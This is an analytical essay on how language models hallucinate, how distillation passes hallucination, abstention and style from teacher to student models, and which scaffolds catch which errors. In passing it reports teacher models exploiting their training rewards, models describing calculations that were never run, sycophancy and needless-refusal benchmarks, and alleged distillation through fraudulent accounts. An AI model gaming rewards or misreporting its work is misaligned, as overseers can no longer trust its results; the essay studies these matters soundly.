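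Unsupported extrapolation is almost the opposite of inventing a missing birthday, because the model follows a real pattern too far. In the Landauer example, a straight line fits the early data and fails later, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model than to a rare fact. Unverifiable rewards are also a plausible explanation for unsupported forecasts. No rater can check a sales figure for 2060, so raters can't tell a firm forecast from a reckless one and may prefer the firmer wording. Overbroad summaries need a different explanation, because a rater could compare them with the source. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters like widely applicable conclusions, but this would explain the summaries only if raters seldom made that comparison.

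The singleton theorem does little to explain category errors. A model that answers "0.05 pascal-seconds" isn't missing a fact about the pipeline, because a pipeline has no viscosity. A model can also learn which things have a viscosity as a general rule, as with spelling, rather than case by case, as with birthdays, so the minimum rate of such errors after pretraining should be low. This fits the programming study by Dasu and colleagues, in which greater model size helped much more with theoretical impossibilities than with nonexistent packages, which a model can identify only by knowing which packages exist.

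A model may accept a nonsensical question because of the competing associations that Hu and colleagues describe, since "viscosity" in a question usually calls for a number with a unit. Another possible cause is that training rarely includes questions without an answer, so models learn to treat every question as if it had one. A preference for agreement and rewards for solving whatever is posed would both strengthen that habit. A developer could separate these causes by training copies of one model on the same problems, but giving some copies nonsensical questions as well and rewarding them for pushing back. If those copies then rejected new category errors but invented as many clause numbers as before, the two kinds of hallucination would have different causes.

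## Distillation: what a student model inherits

A student model could pick up its teacher's caution, its hallucinations, or only its writing style, depending partly on the form of distillation and the prompts the teacher answered.

### Probabilities and written answers

In one form of distillation, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, as if a person had written them. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is available only through a commercial chat service.

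In the other form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, define the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*₁ + *α* *L*₂.

- *L*₁ is the ordinary loss for predicting text. It is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the token that actually comes next.
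- *L*₂ = *τ*² Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's probabilities *p*, summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary.
- *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts.
- *τ* is a temperature. Above 1, it evens out both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

Suppose a user asks which standard covers a product. The teacher assigns 50% probability to one standard, 30% to another and 20% to "no such standard". The table compares three possible students, assuming that each reply is a single token and *τ* is 1.

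| Student's probabilities | Loss on the teacher's top answer | Loss on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| 62%, 37%, 1% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.69 | 0 |

Training on the teacher's top answer alone favours the first student, which has lost the teacher's uncertainty. The third student retains that uncertainty and is favoured when the training target is the teacher's probabilities. The second student still divides probability between the two standards but gives almost none to the possibility that neither exists, and this accounts for all of its loss in the last column.

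The user may not notice the difference. If the program always picks the most probable reply, the first and third students both name the first standard. The third student's uncertainty is useful only if the developer acts on it, for example by making the model abstain when no reply reaches 75% probability.

Written answers can also convey the teacher's uncertainty to the student if the developer samples several for each prompt. If the teacher answers "no such standard" 20% of the time, a single sample has an 80% chance of omitting that answer. The chance that every sample omits it falls to 33% with five samples and 11% with ten. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, observe that developers usually sample only one answer per prompt. They recommend averaging over several and report that their corrections reduced hallucination in language models.

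More samples can't correct the teacher's own errors, though. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, Cui and Pei prove that the student's expected error is the sum of the teacher's own error, error from randomness in the teacher's answers, and noise in the data. Averaging reduces only the error from randomness. By analogy, a teacher that always cites a nonexistent clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 will pass it on to the student, however many answers the developer collects.

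### A small gain in faithful summaries

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether learning from a larger teacher's probabilities reduces hallucination. They fine-tuned students from three model families on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, with and without those probabilities. The students then summarised news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM datasets.

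Two automatic measures scored the summaries. Factual consistency is a model's assessment of whether the article supports the summary. Factual rate comes from a classifier based on how much the student attended to the article while writing. The table gives both as percentages, first without distillation and then with the heaviest weight on the teacher.

| Student and teacher | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
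|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B from 13B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B from 70B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B from 32B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

The largest gain in consistency is 2.4 points, and scores often had a standard deviation of a point or more across training runs. The factual rate fell at every weight tested for Llama 2 on XSUM and for Llama 3.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. The table supports only a small improvement that depends on the measure, and it includes no significance test, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that distillation "significantly mitigates hallucination".

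An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows why the measures need care. The article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is joining Sale Sharks. The student trained without a teacher left this out and described the club's history, which the article doesn't mention. The distilled student summarised the right news but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but the article they print doesn't give the contract's length. The detail may be true, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination, which is the kind of error the method should reduce.

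The experiment covers only faithfulness to a supplied text. It doesn't show whether a distilled student invents fewer standards when it answers from memory.

### When the teacher is unsure

Preserving the teacher's uncertainty is a drawback when the training text contains the right answer. If the text names the first standard and *α* is 0.5, the student's target is 75%, 15% and 10%, whereas training on the text alone would set the target for the first standard at 100%.

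He and colleagues measured this drawback with students of 1 billion parameters and teachers of up to 13 billion. When a student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall of facts. During mid-training, a later stage in which a model continues to predict text from a smaller, carefully chosen corpus, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

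The explanation is that the facts still to be learned were disproportionately those the teacher was unsure of. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of, but only 5% of those it was least certain of. For the least certain group, distillation roughly halved the training signal towards the right answer. He and colleagues therefore had the student copy the teacher only where the teacher was confident and learn from the text elsewhere. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point, a gap that closed after post-training.

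A teacher model is probably unsure of article numbers in little-known laws, so this matters for fabricated authority. But He and colleagues counted right answers, which doesn't show whether a student that recalls fewer facts invents more or abstains more.

Written answers also have an advantage where only one continuation is right. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) calls these places "bridges" and calls places where many continuations would do "gardens". A student generates text from its own earlier tokens, so one wrong token at a bridge can spoil the rest of the answer. Training on written answers suppresses these errors, though the student then imitates its teacher less closely. A clause number is a bridge by this definition, while the best wording of a caveat is more like a garden. This suggests mixing the two forms, as the paper does.

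*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined student models that had solved problems correctly before distillation and failed afterwards. It attributes some of their factual errors to overconfidence inherited from teachers that had learned to exploit the rewards in their own training. Other students reached the right intermediate answer, started rechecking it, and switched to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same partial answers, they stayed correct in 89% to 95% of cases, so this instability came from distillation itself and not from the teachers.

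### Style passes on more easily than judgement

A teacher model's writing style is easy to detect in its students. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students answering new prompts reproduced their own teacher's typical part-of-speech sequences, in both mathematics and conversation. The pattern held for students of different sizes and did not depend only on copied formatting.

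Student models also inherit their teachers' habits of action. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used Claude's full range of actions. But its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's tool patterns and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so acting like the teacher had very little to do with solving the problem.

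Probabilities can even transmit facts that the training examples don't contain. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), researchers made teachers memorise a set of input-and-answer pairs, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for only some of the pairs. The students also learned something about the pairs they hadn't seen. A developer who removes every false claim from a teacher's written answers therefore can't assume that its probabilities won't transmit those claims.

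### Models said to have learned from Claude

Pushback is harder to copy than style, because the student has to recognise when a premise is false. Ashita Orbis looked for pushback in the BullshitBench results by sorting models according to whether they had allegedly learned from Claude. Scores run from 0 to 2.

| Group | Configurations | Average score | Average length in characters | Clear pushback that flags nonsense |
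|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 20 | 1.352 | 1,488 | 29.3% |
| Allegedly trained on Claude's outputs | 6 | 0.646 | 4,448 | 24.5% |
| Independent models | 48 | 0.656 | 3,856 | 11.2% |

Ashita Orbis concludes that training on Claude did not pass on Claude's resistance to nonsense. The independent group leaves out Qwen 3.5, whose two configurations averaged 1.615. Including them would raise the group's average to about 0.69, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

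The pattern is slightly different in the last column. When the allegedly distilled models did push back, they flagged nonsense about as often as Claude and twice as often as the independent models. They may have learned how Claude words an objection but not when to object, which would fit the evidence on style. With so few configurations, the result could also be chance.

The claim that these student models were distilled from Claude is an allegation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic cites IP addresses, account data and confirmation from partners, but outsiders can't examine most of this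 evidence. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, since it competes with these laboratories and uses the case to argue for export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, presented the claim as an accusation, whereas Ashita Orbis refers to "confirmed distillers".

Even if the allegation is entirely true, the comparison is weak evidence about what distillation can transfer. Anthropic names the laboratories but not the model versions that BullshitBench tested, so some of those versions may have learned little or nothing from Claude. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of the training data came from Claude, or how later training changed any habits the models picked up. The group average also hides differences between laboratories, since DeepSeek's models averaged 0.428 and the other two laboratories' models must have averaged more than 0.646. DeepSeek also had by far the fewest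 exchanges, but three laboratories are too few to reveal a trend.

The prompts are the biggest problem. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and some prompts asked Claude to grade other answers. Anthropic doesn't mention false premises in its statement. If the questions were sound, Claude's answers contained no pushback for a student model to copy.

A controlled study by Rath (2026), *What the Abstention Option Measures*, supports this explanation. Rath trained small student models on larger models' answers to about 52,000 ordinary instructions. The test questions described two people and asked which one fitted a stereotype, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer was "unknown". After distillation, most of the students' new stereotyped answers were to questions that their own teachers had declined to answer by choosing a person.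 The training instructions had almost never called for a refusal, so the teachers' answers gave the students few examples of this behaviour.

Picking a person by stereotype is an unsupported extrapolation from a group to an individual, so Rath's test is relevant to one of the three kinds of hallucination. Before training, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose "unknown" on 77% of these questions. Distillation turned 10% to 15% of those refusals into a choice of one person. Fine-tuning on human answers to the same prompts did the same to 6% to 10%. Most of the loss therefore comes from any further training, and distillation adds a few points. Rath found no consistent difference for students whose refusals were already unstable.

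### Teaching a student to abstain

Distillation can transfer abstention from teacher to student when the training data include unanswerable questions. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, trained students on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages that don't always contain the answer. The students wrote the answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each step, so they got guidance on their own mistakes.

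| Student | Correct abstention before | After ordinary distillation | After the contrastive method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7% | 69.9% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 69.5% |

The contrastive method adds a second teacher that is weaker than the student. It reinforces tokens that the strong teacher prefers and suppresses those that the weak one prefers. However, most of the gain came from ordinary distillation. Qwen's student abstained correctly more often than its teacher. The students' rate of exactly correct answers also rose, from 60% to 71% for Qwen with ordinary distillation, so they hadn't just learned to abstain from everything.

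Other attempts have taught students a much cruder rule. Rath added examples of choosing "unknown" to a student's training data, then tested the student on answerable science questions with "Cannot be determined" as an extra option. The original model chose that option on 14% of the questions. The student chose it on 63% when the added examples made up 1% of its training data, and on 95% when they made up 7%. Without the extra option, it answered about as accurately as before. It had learned to choose the option whenever it appeared, which would look like excellent caution on a test with only unanswerable questions.

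A teacher's refusals also reflect the limits of its own knowledge, and a smaller student usually knows less. Copying the teacher's confident answers can therefore encourage the student to guess, as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may do. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by testing which questions a model can answer and then training it to decline the rest. These methods can still make a model decline too often or too rarely.

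Distilling a teacher's reasoning may reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, across 20 datasets that included questions with false premises. One was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions where they should have abstained, and they often answered even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The paper also found that abstention fell in another model family after training with rewards for checkable answers, which involves no teacher. The cause may therefore be the emphasis on solving problems rather than distillation itself.

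None of these studies deliberately trains a student to copy a teacher's pushback on false premises, and none reports results for all three kinds of hallucination, so it is untested whether students resist some kinds better than others. A difference is plausible because a teacher's examples could convey a general rule about which things have physical properties, but not one about which certificates exist. A student that copied its teacher's denials without knowing which certificates exist could reject genuine ones as well as fake ones.

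## Scaffolding: which errors outside checks can catch

A student model that has learned to doubt certificates still needs a list of the real ones, which scaffolding can supply without retraining. Developers mainly use four kinds of scaffolding: instructions to question premises, search, tools that look up or calculate a value, and review of the answer by the same model or another. Search has the best evidence, most of it about references to published work. No study described here tests any of the four against category errors.

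### Instructions to question the premise

The simplest scaffold is a sentence that the developer adds to every request, such as "Before you answer, check that everything the question takes for granted is true." It gives the model no new information, so it can help only where the model could already recognise the error.

Earlier results on instructions are mixed. Telling Qwen3.5-9B to check facts restored about a fifth of the corrections it had left out during tasks. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made their research summaries broader. But when Sun and colleagues asked models to list their inferences about a user and mark each as stated or inferred, the models made few errors.

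The last instruction may have worked better because it required a visible judgement on each item, whereas "be accurate" leaves the model to decide what to do. If so, a developer should ask the model to list the question's assumptions and label each one true, false or unknown before it answers. The instruction should also tell the model to begin its answer by pointing out any false assumption, since GPT-5.4 often questioned a premise in its reasoning and then solved the problem anyway. Both suggestions are inferences, which a developer could test with questions about invented certificates and impossible quantities.

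### Search and the sources behind a claim

With search, the program sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the prompt, so the model can draw on them when it writes its answer.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

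GPT-5-mini judged the answers. It searched the web for each claim, read the cited source in full where necessary, and marked the claim as a hallucination if the reference didn't exist or didn't support it. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims per answer. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looked for nonexistent packages, functions and arguments, and marked the whole answer as a hallucination if it found even one.

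The table gives the hallucination rates without and with search for the two models that the researchers tested both ways.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

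Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations tested, at 30.2%. All the models date from 2025, and several developers have since released newer ones, so current assistants may do better.

Search slightly raised two of the eight hallucination rates, though both increases are small enough to be chance. On legal cases, turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 33.5%, and adding search did not lower it further.

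For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the share of claims for which the reference itself failed. Subtracting that from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
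| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

The first two columns are both fabricated authority, but search affected them very differently. It removed about four fifths of the faulty references for each model. Misreported sources halved for Claude and hardly changed for GPT-5.2 as a share of all claims. (As a share of claims with a real reference, they fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2, because more of its references were real.)

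One likely reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model can find the right title but have to guess what the paper reports. Claude also cited more encyclopedic sources and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2, so part of its advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

The judge's published instructions, written for legal cases, are strict. A reference fails if it gives the wrong year for a real source or if the judge can't find the source, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. The figures in the faulty-references column are therefore upper limits on invented references, and some of the unsupported claims may be minor overstatements.

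Errors also carried over between turns. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models build on their own mistakes, but the follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they asked for more specific details. Either way, a developer should check every turn, because an invented reference that isn't caught becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next answer.

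### Lookup tools and calculators

A lookup tool takes values from a maintained list, such as a parts catalogue. The case for using one is stronger for longer answers. If each item in a ten-item parts list has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each item had a 99% chance, the figure for the whole list would be about 90%. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, use the first calculation to argue for reducing errors item by item. They add that it assumes errors are independent, but a model that misreads one requirement often gets every item that depends on it wrong.

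The researchers work at Trane Technologies and use language models with data from heating and cooling equipment. They compared five procedures with a plain prompt, running each procedure 100 times on one fixed task.

| Procedure | How it works | Judged better than the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Data registry | Adds structured records to the prompt | 100 of 100 |
| Single-task agents | Replaces one call that has four roles with four calls that have one role each | 80 of 100 |
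| Glossary | Adds definitions of technical terms and abbreviations | 77 of 100 |
| Repetition | Repeats the prompt until two successive answers are similar | 75 of 100 |
| Decomposition | Extracts the facts from the request, then writes from those facts | 34 of 100 |

GPT-5 both wrote and judged all the answers. The registry's perfect score means that, on a single task, GPT-5 preferred answers with relevant data to answers without it. A preferred answer can still contain false statements, and Freeman and colleagues do not claim that better verdicts mean correct answers. They later revised four of the procedures and ran each revision ten times. Decomposition improved most, to 80%, but eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

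The glossary addressed a fault the researchers had seen in use. The model interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and then named the wrong component in its diagnoses. A glossary could also help with metaphors, though no one in the study tried this. If a company has defined "pipeline viscosity" as a number of days, a glossary entry with that definition gives the model a quantity it can report.

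A calculator prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't catch wrong inputs. For example, it will compute a Reynolds number, which describes fluid flow, from figures for a sales pipeline. The scaffold should also insert the result directly into the answer, because some models' answers have described calculations that were never run.

### Review by the same model or another

Repetition is the simplest form of self-review, and the 75% in the table is better evidence about the judge than about the procedure. Each repetition is a fresh answer to the same prompt, and the procedure stopped when GPT-5 decided that two answers were similar enough. The researchers then compared the last answer with the first. When the procedure stops after two answers, the second has no advantage over the first, so an impartial judge should prefer it no more than half the time. Longer runs could produce a real gain by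 discarding an unusual first answer, but the verdicts may also reflect a bias in the judge.

Agreement between answers would be weak evidence even with a better judge. A model that predicts a clause 8.5 after 8.4 may cite it every time, even if it doesn't exist, and the procedure would accept the citation as soon as two answers matched. Freeman and colleagues make the general point that stable answers are not necessarily correct.

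Using a different model as the reviewer may not make the check more independent. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had made up, and other models answered them. No option could be true, yet the other models chose the one marked correct far more often than chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models trained in similar ways find similar inventions plausible. The wording of the options may also have hinted at the intended answer, so the result doesn't prove that the models held the same false belief. The explanation matters little to a developer, because a reviewer that finds another model's invention plausible will approve it.

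A reviewer catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain an invented certificate. A reviewer that misses 20% of them lets two through. If the reviewer tends to find the same inventions plausible and misses 80%, eight get through, and its approval makes those answers look more trustworthy.

Reviewers do better when they read the source. On about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, the HalluHard judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. The FalseCite judge, which had no internet access, did worse on a different test.

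The annotators needed around ten hours for those ten answers because they had to understand the papers first. An older automatic method that reads only the short extracts shown by a search engine agreed with the annotators on 82% of the judgements about whether claims were supported. The gap between 82% and 88% is about seven claims, so the test is too small to establish how much reading the full texts helps.

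### Scaffolds that change the question

Scaffolding can also do harm by changing what the model sees. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

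ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions, and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance for treating scores as equivalent. A third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a prompt into parts, sends them to separate model calls ("workers") and combines the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one additional failure in every 14 answers.

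The splitting step often lost the answer options. In a sample of 150 prompts, 75 contained options when they reached that step, but no worker position received them in more than five prompts. The final step received the whole question, but it chose an option based on answers the workers had written without seeing the options. In a separate experiment, three workers each got the full question. Their combined answers passed in 837 of 1,100 open-ended cases, compared with 843 for direct answers. This suggests that the lost context caused the worse results in the first experiment, although the two experiments used different questions and scaffolds.

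The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing every combination of model and scaffold. Switching from multiple choice to open answers also changed scores, by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks' question sets. A developer who adds a check and changes the answer format at the same time therefore can't tell which one affected the score.

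These benchmarks don't count the three kinds of hallucination, but the result suggests that a check for category errors should cover the whole question, because such an error lies in combining terms that don't look wrong on their own. A worker that receives only "Calculate *ρvL*/*μ* for 40, 0.5, 6 and 0.05" has no sign that the numbers describe sales.

### Matching checks to the three kinds

The following matches are largely inferences from how the checks work. The exception is search for research references, which Fan and colleagues measured.

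| Kind | Check | What gets past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | Look up the source in a registry or by search | A real source that doesn't support the claim | Measured for research references, inferred for standards and certificates |
| Unsupported extrapolation | Compare the conclusion with a stated limit or range | A conclusion inside the limit but beyond the evidence | Inferred |
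| Category error | Compare the property and its unit with a list of things that can have them | An invented unit, or a thing that the list doesn't cover | Inferred |

In the HalluHard figures for Claude Opus 4.5 without search, even a perfect registry check on research references would remove only 38.6 of every 100 claims. Of the 61.4 left, 45.4 (74%) would still be unsupported, and a person or program would also have to read the sources to catch them.

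A source that is missing from a catalogue may still be real, because catalogues can omit withdrawn editions, drafts, national standards or private certification schemes. But the list of clauses in one edition of a standard is complete, so a clause missing from it doesn't exist in that edition. A program should therefore report "not found" when a source is missing from a catalogue, and "does not exist" only when a clause is missing from an edition's list.

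The distinction matters most for obscure sources. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about fabricated artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more readily on the fabricated items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Registries are also most likely to lack obscure sources, so a program that treated every missing entry as an invention would sometimes reject the true answers that users find hardest to check.

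Bounds checks work only if someone has specified the right limit, which need not be physical. If a database records that a trial enrolled people aged 18 to 65, a program could flag a conclusion about ten-year-olds. It would still pass a claim about all adults of working age, although the trial may have excluded pregnant women or people with kidney disease. Few limits apply to a forecast of sales in 2060, so it is better to check whether the sentence states the assumption behind the figure.

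### One answer through three checks

Suppose that a chip maker asks an assistant for a paragraph for its annual report. The paragraph should give the energy use of its chips in 50 years, mention clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001, and report the viscosity of its sales pipeline. The assistant drafts this text, which combines earlier examples:

"In line with clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001, we project that our chips will use 3.0 × 10⁻²³ joules per operation in 50 years. Our sales pipeline has a viscosity of 0.05 pascal-seconds."

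The registry check finds ISO/IEC 42001 in the ISO catalogue. If the program checks nothing else, the first sentence passes. If it also has the standard's table of contents, it finds that clause 8 ends at 8.4 and rejects the citation. Changing the number to 8.4 would pass the check, but a reader of the standard would still see the error, because clause 8.4 concerns the impact of AI systems, not the energy use of chips.

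The bounds check rejects the forecast because it is about a hundred times lower than Landauer's bound. A program that only required energy to be positive would accept it. Even with the right limit, the program would accept the trend's figure for year 30, whether or not the company has evidence that the trend will last that long. The program could also raise a false alarm if the company planned to build reversible chips.

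The unit check passes the last sentence because the pascal-second is the correct unit of viscosity. It would catch "a viscosity of 0.05 metres" or a Reynolds number calculated from deals and weeks. To catch the last sentence, the program needs a list of things that have a viscosity, and it has to recognise that this pipeline doesn't carry oil.

An invented unit is harder to catch. If the draft had given the viscosity as "0.05 flow units", the program would have nothing to compare the unit with. It could flag every unknown unit, but then it would also flag a score that the company had defined and measured properly. A better check is to require the procedure that produced the number, because a figure that the assistant made up for one answer has no such procedure.

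If the assistant only deleted the sentences that failed the checks, the company would still believe in clause 8.5 and the viscosity, because both came from its own request. The assistant would do better to state that clause 8 has no such subclause, give the year in which the trend would meet the limit, and explain that a sales pipeline has no viscosity. The checks should therefore cover the question as well as the draft.

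### Whether scaffolding only hides the defect

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* describes hallucination as a defect of the transformer that "scaffolding can mask but never resolve". Its example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons on celestial motion influenced Aristotle, who lived about 1,900 years earlier. A model may write a fluent account of the influence because the names and topics often occur together. The paper acknowledges that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attributes the improvement to later training and outside filters, and predicts that such errors will return in other forms.

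A scaffold could catch the error in this example. According to the paper, a model that accepts the false story can often give both men's dates correctly when asked. The scaffold could ask for the dates separately, compare them and reject any story in which a teacher was born after his pupil died. The user would then get a correct answer, although the model would be unchanged. This would resolve the defect in the whole system, which is all the user deals with, but only hide the defect in the model.

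The prediction that errors return in other forms is easier to test. If search only replaced one kind of error with another, real references attached to unsupported claims should become more common as faulty references become rarer. This did not happen on HalluHard's research questions. With search, the share of supported claims rose by 23 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 54 for Claude Opus 4.5, while misreported sources held steady for one model and fell for the other. Other kinds of error, which the judge did not check for, could still have increased.

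The paper's argument is stronger for errors that nobody anticipated. A program can compare dates, apply Landauer's bound or consult a list of things that have a viscosity only if someone has thought of that check beforehand, and users can combine concepts in more ways than anyone can list. The gain from search also depends on the tool being available, since Claude Opus 4.5 returns to a rate of 60% without it.

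A developer might try to make the gain permanent by training a student model on answers that a teacher model wrote with search. The student would learn to cite sources precisely, but without search it would have to recall them from memory. Like fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, this could teach it to invent more references.
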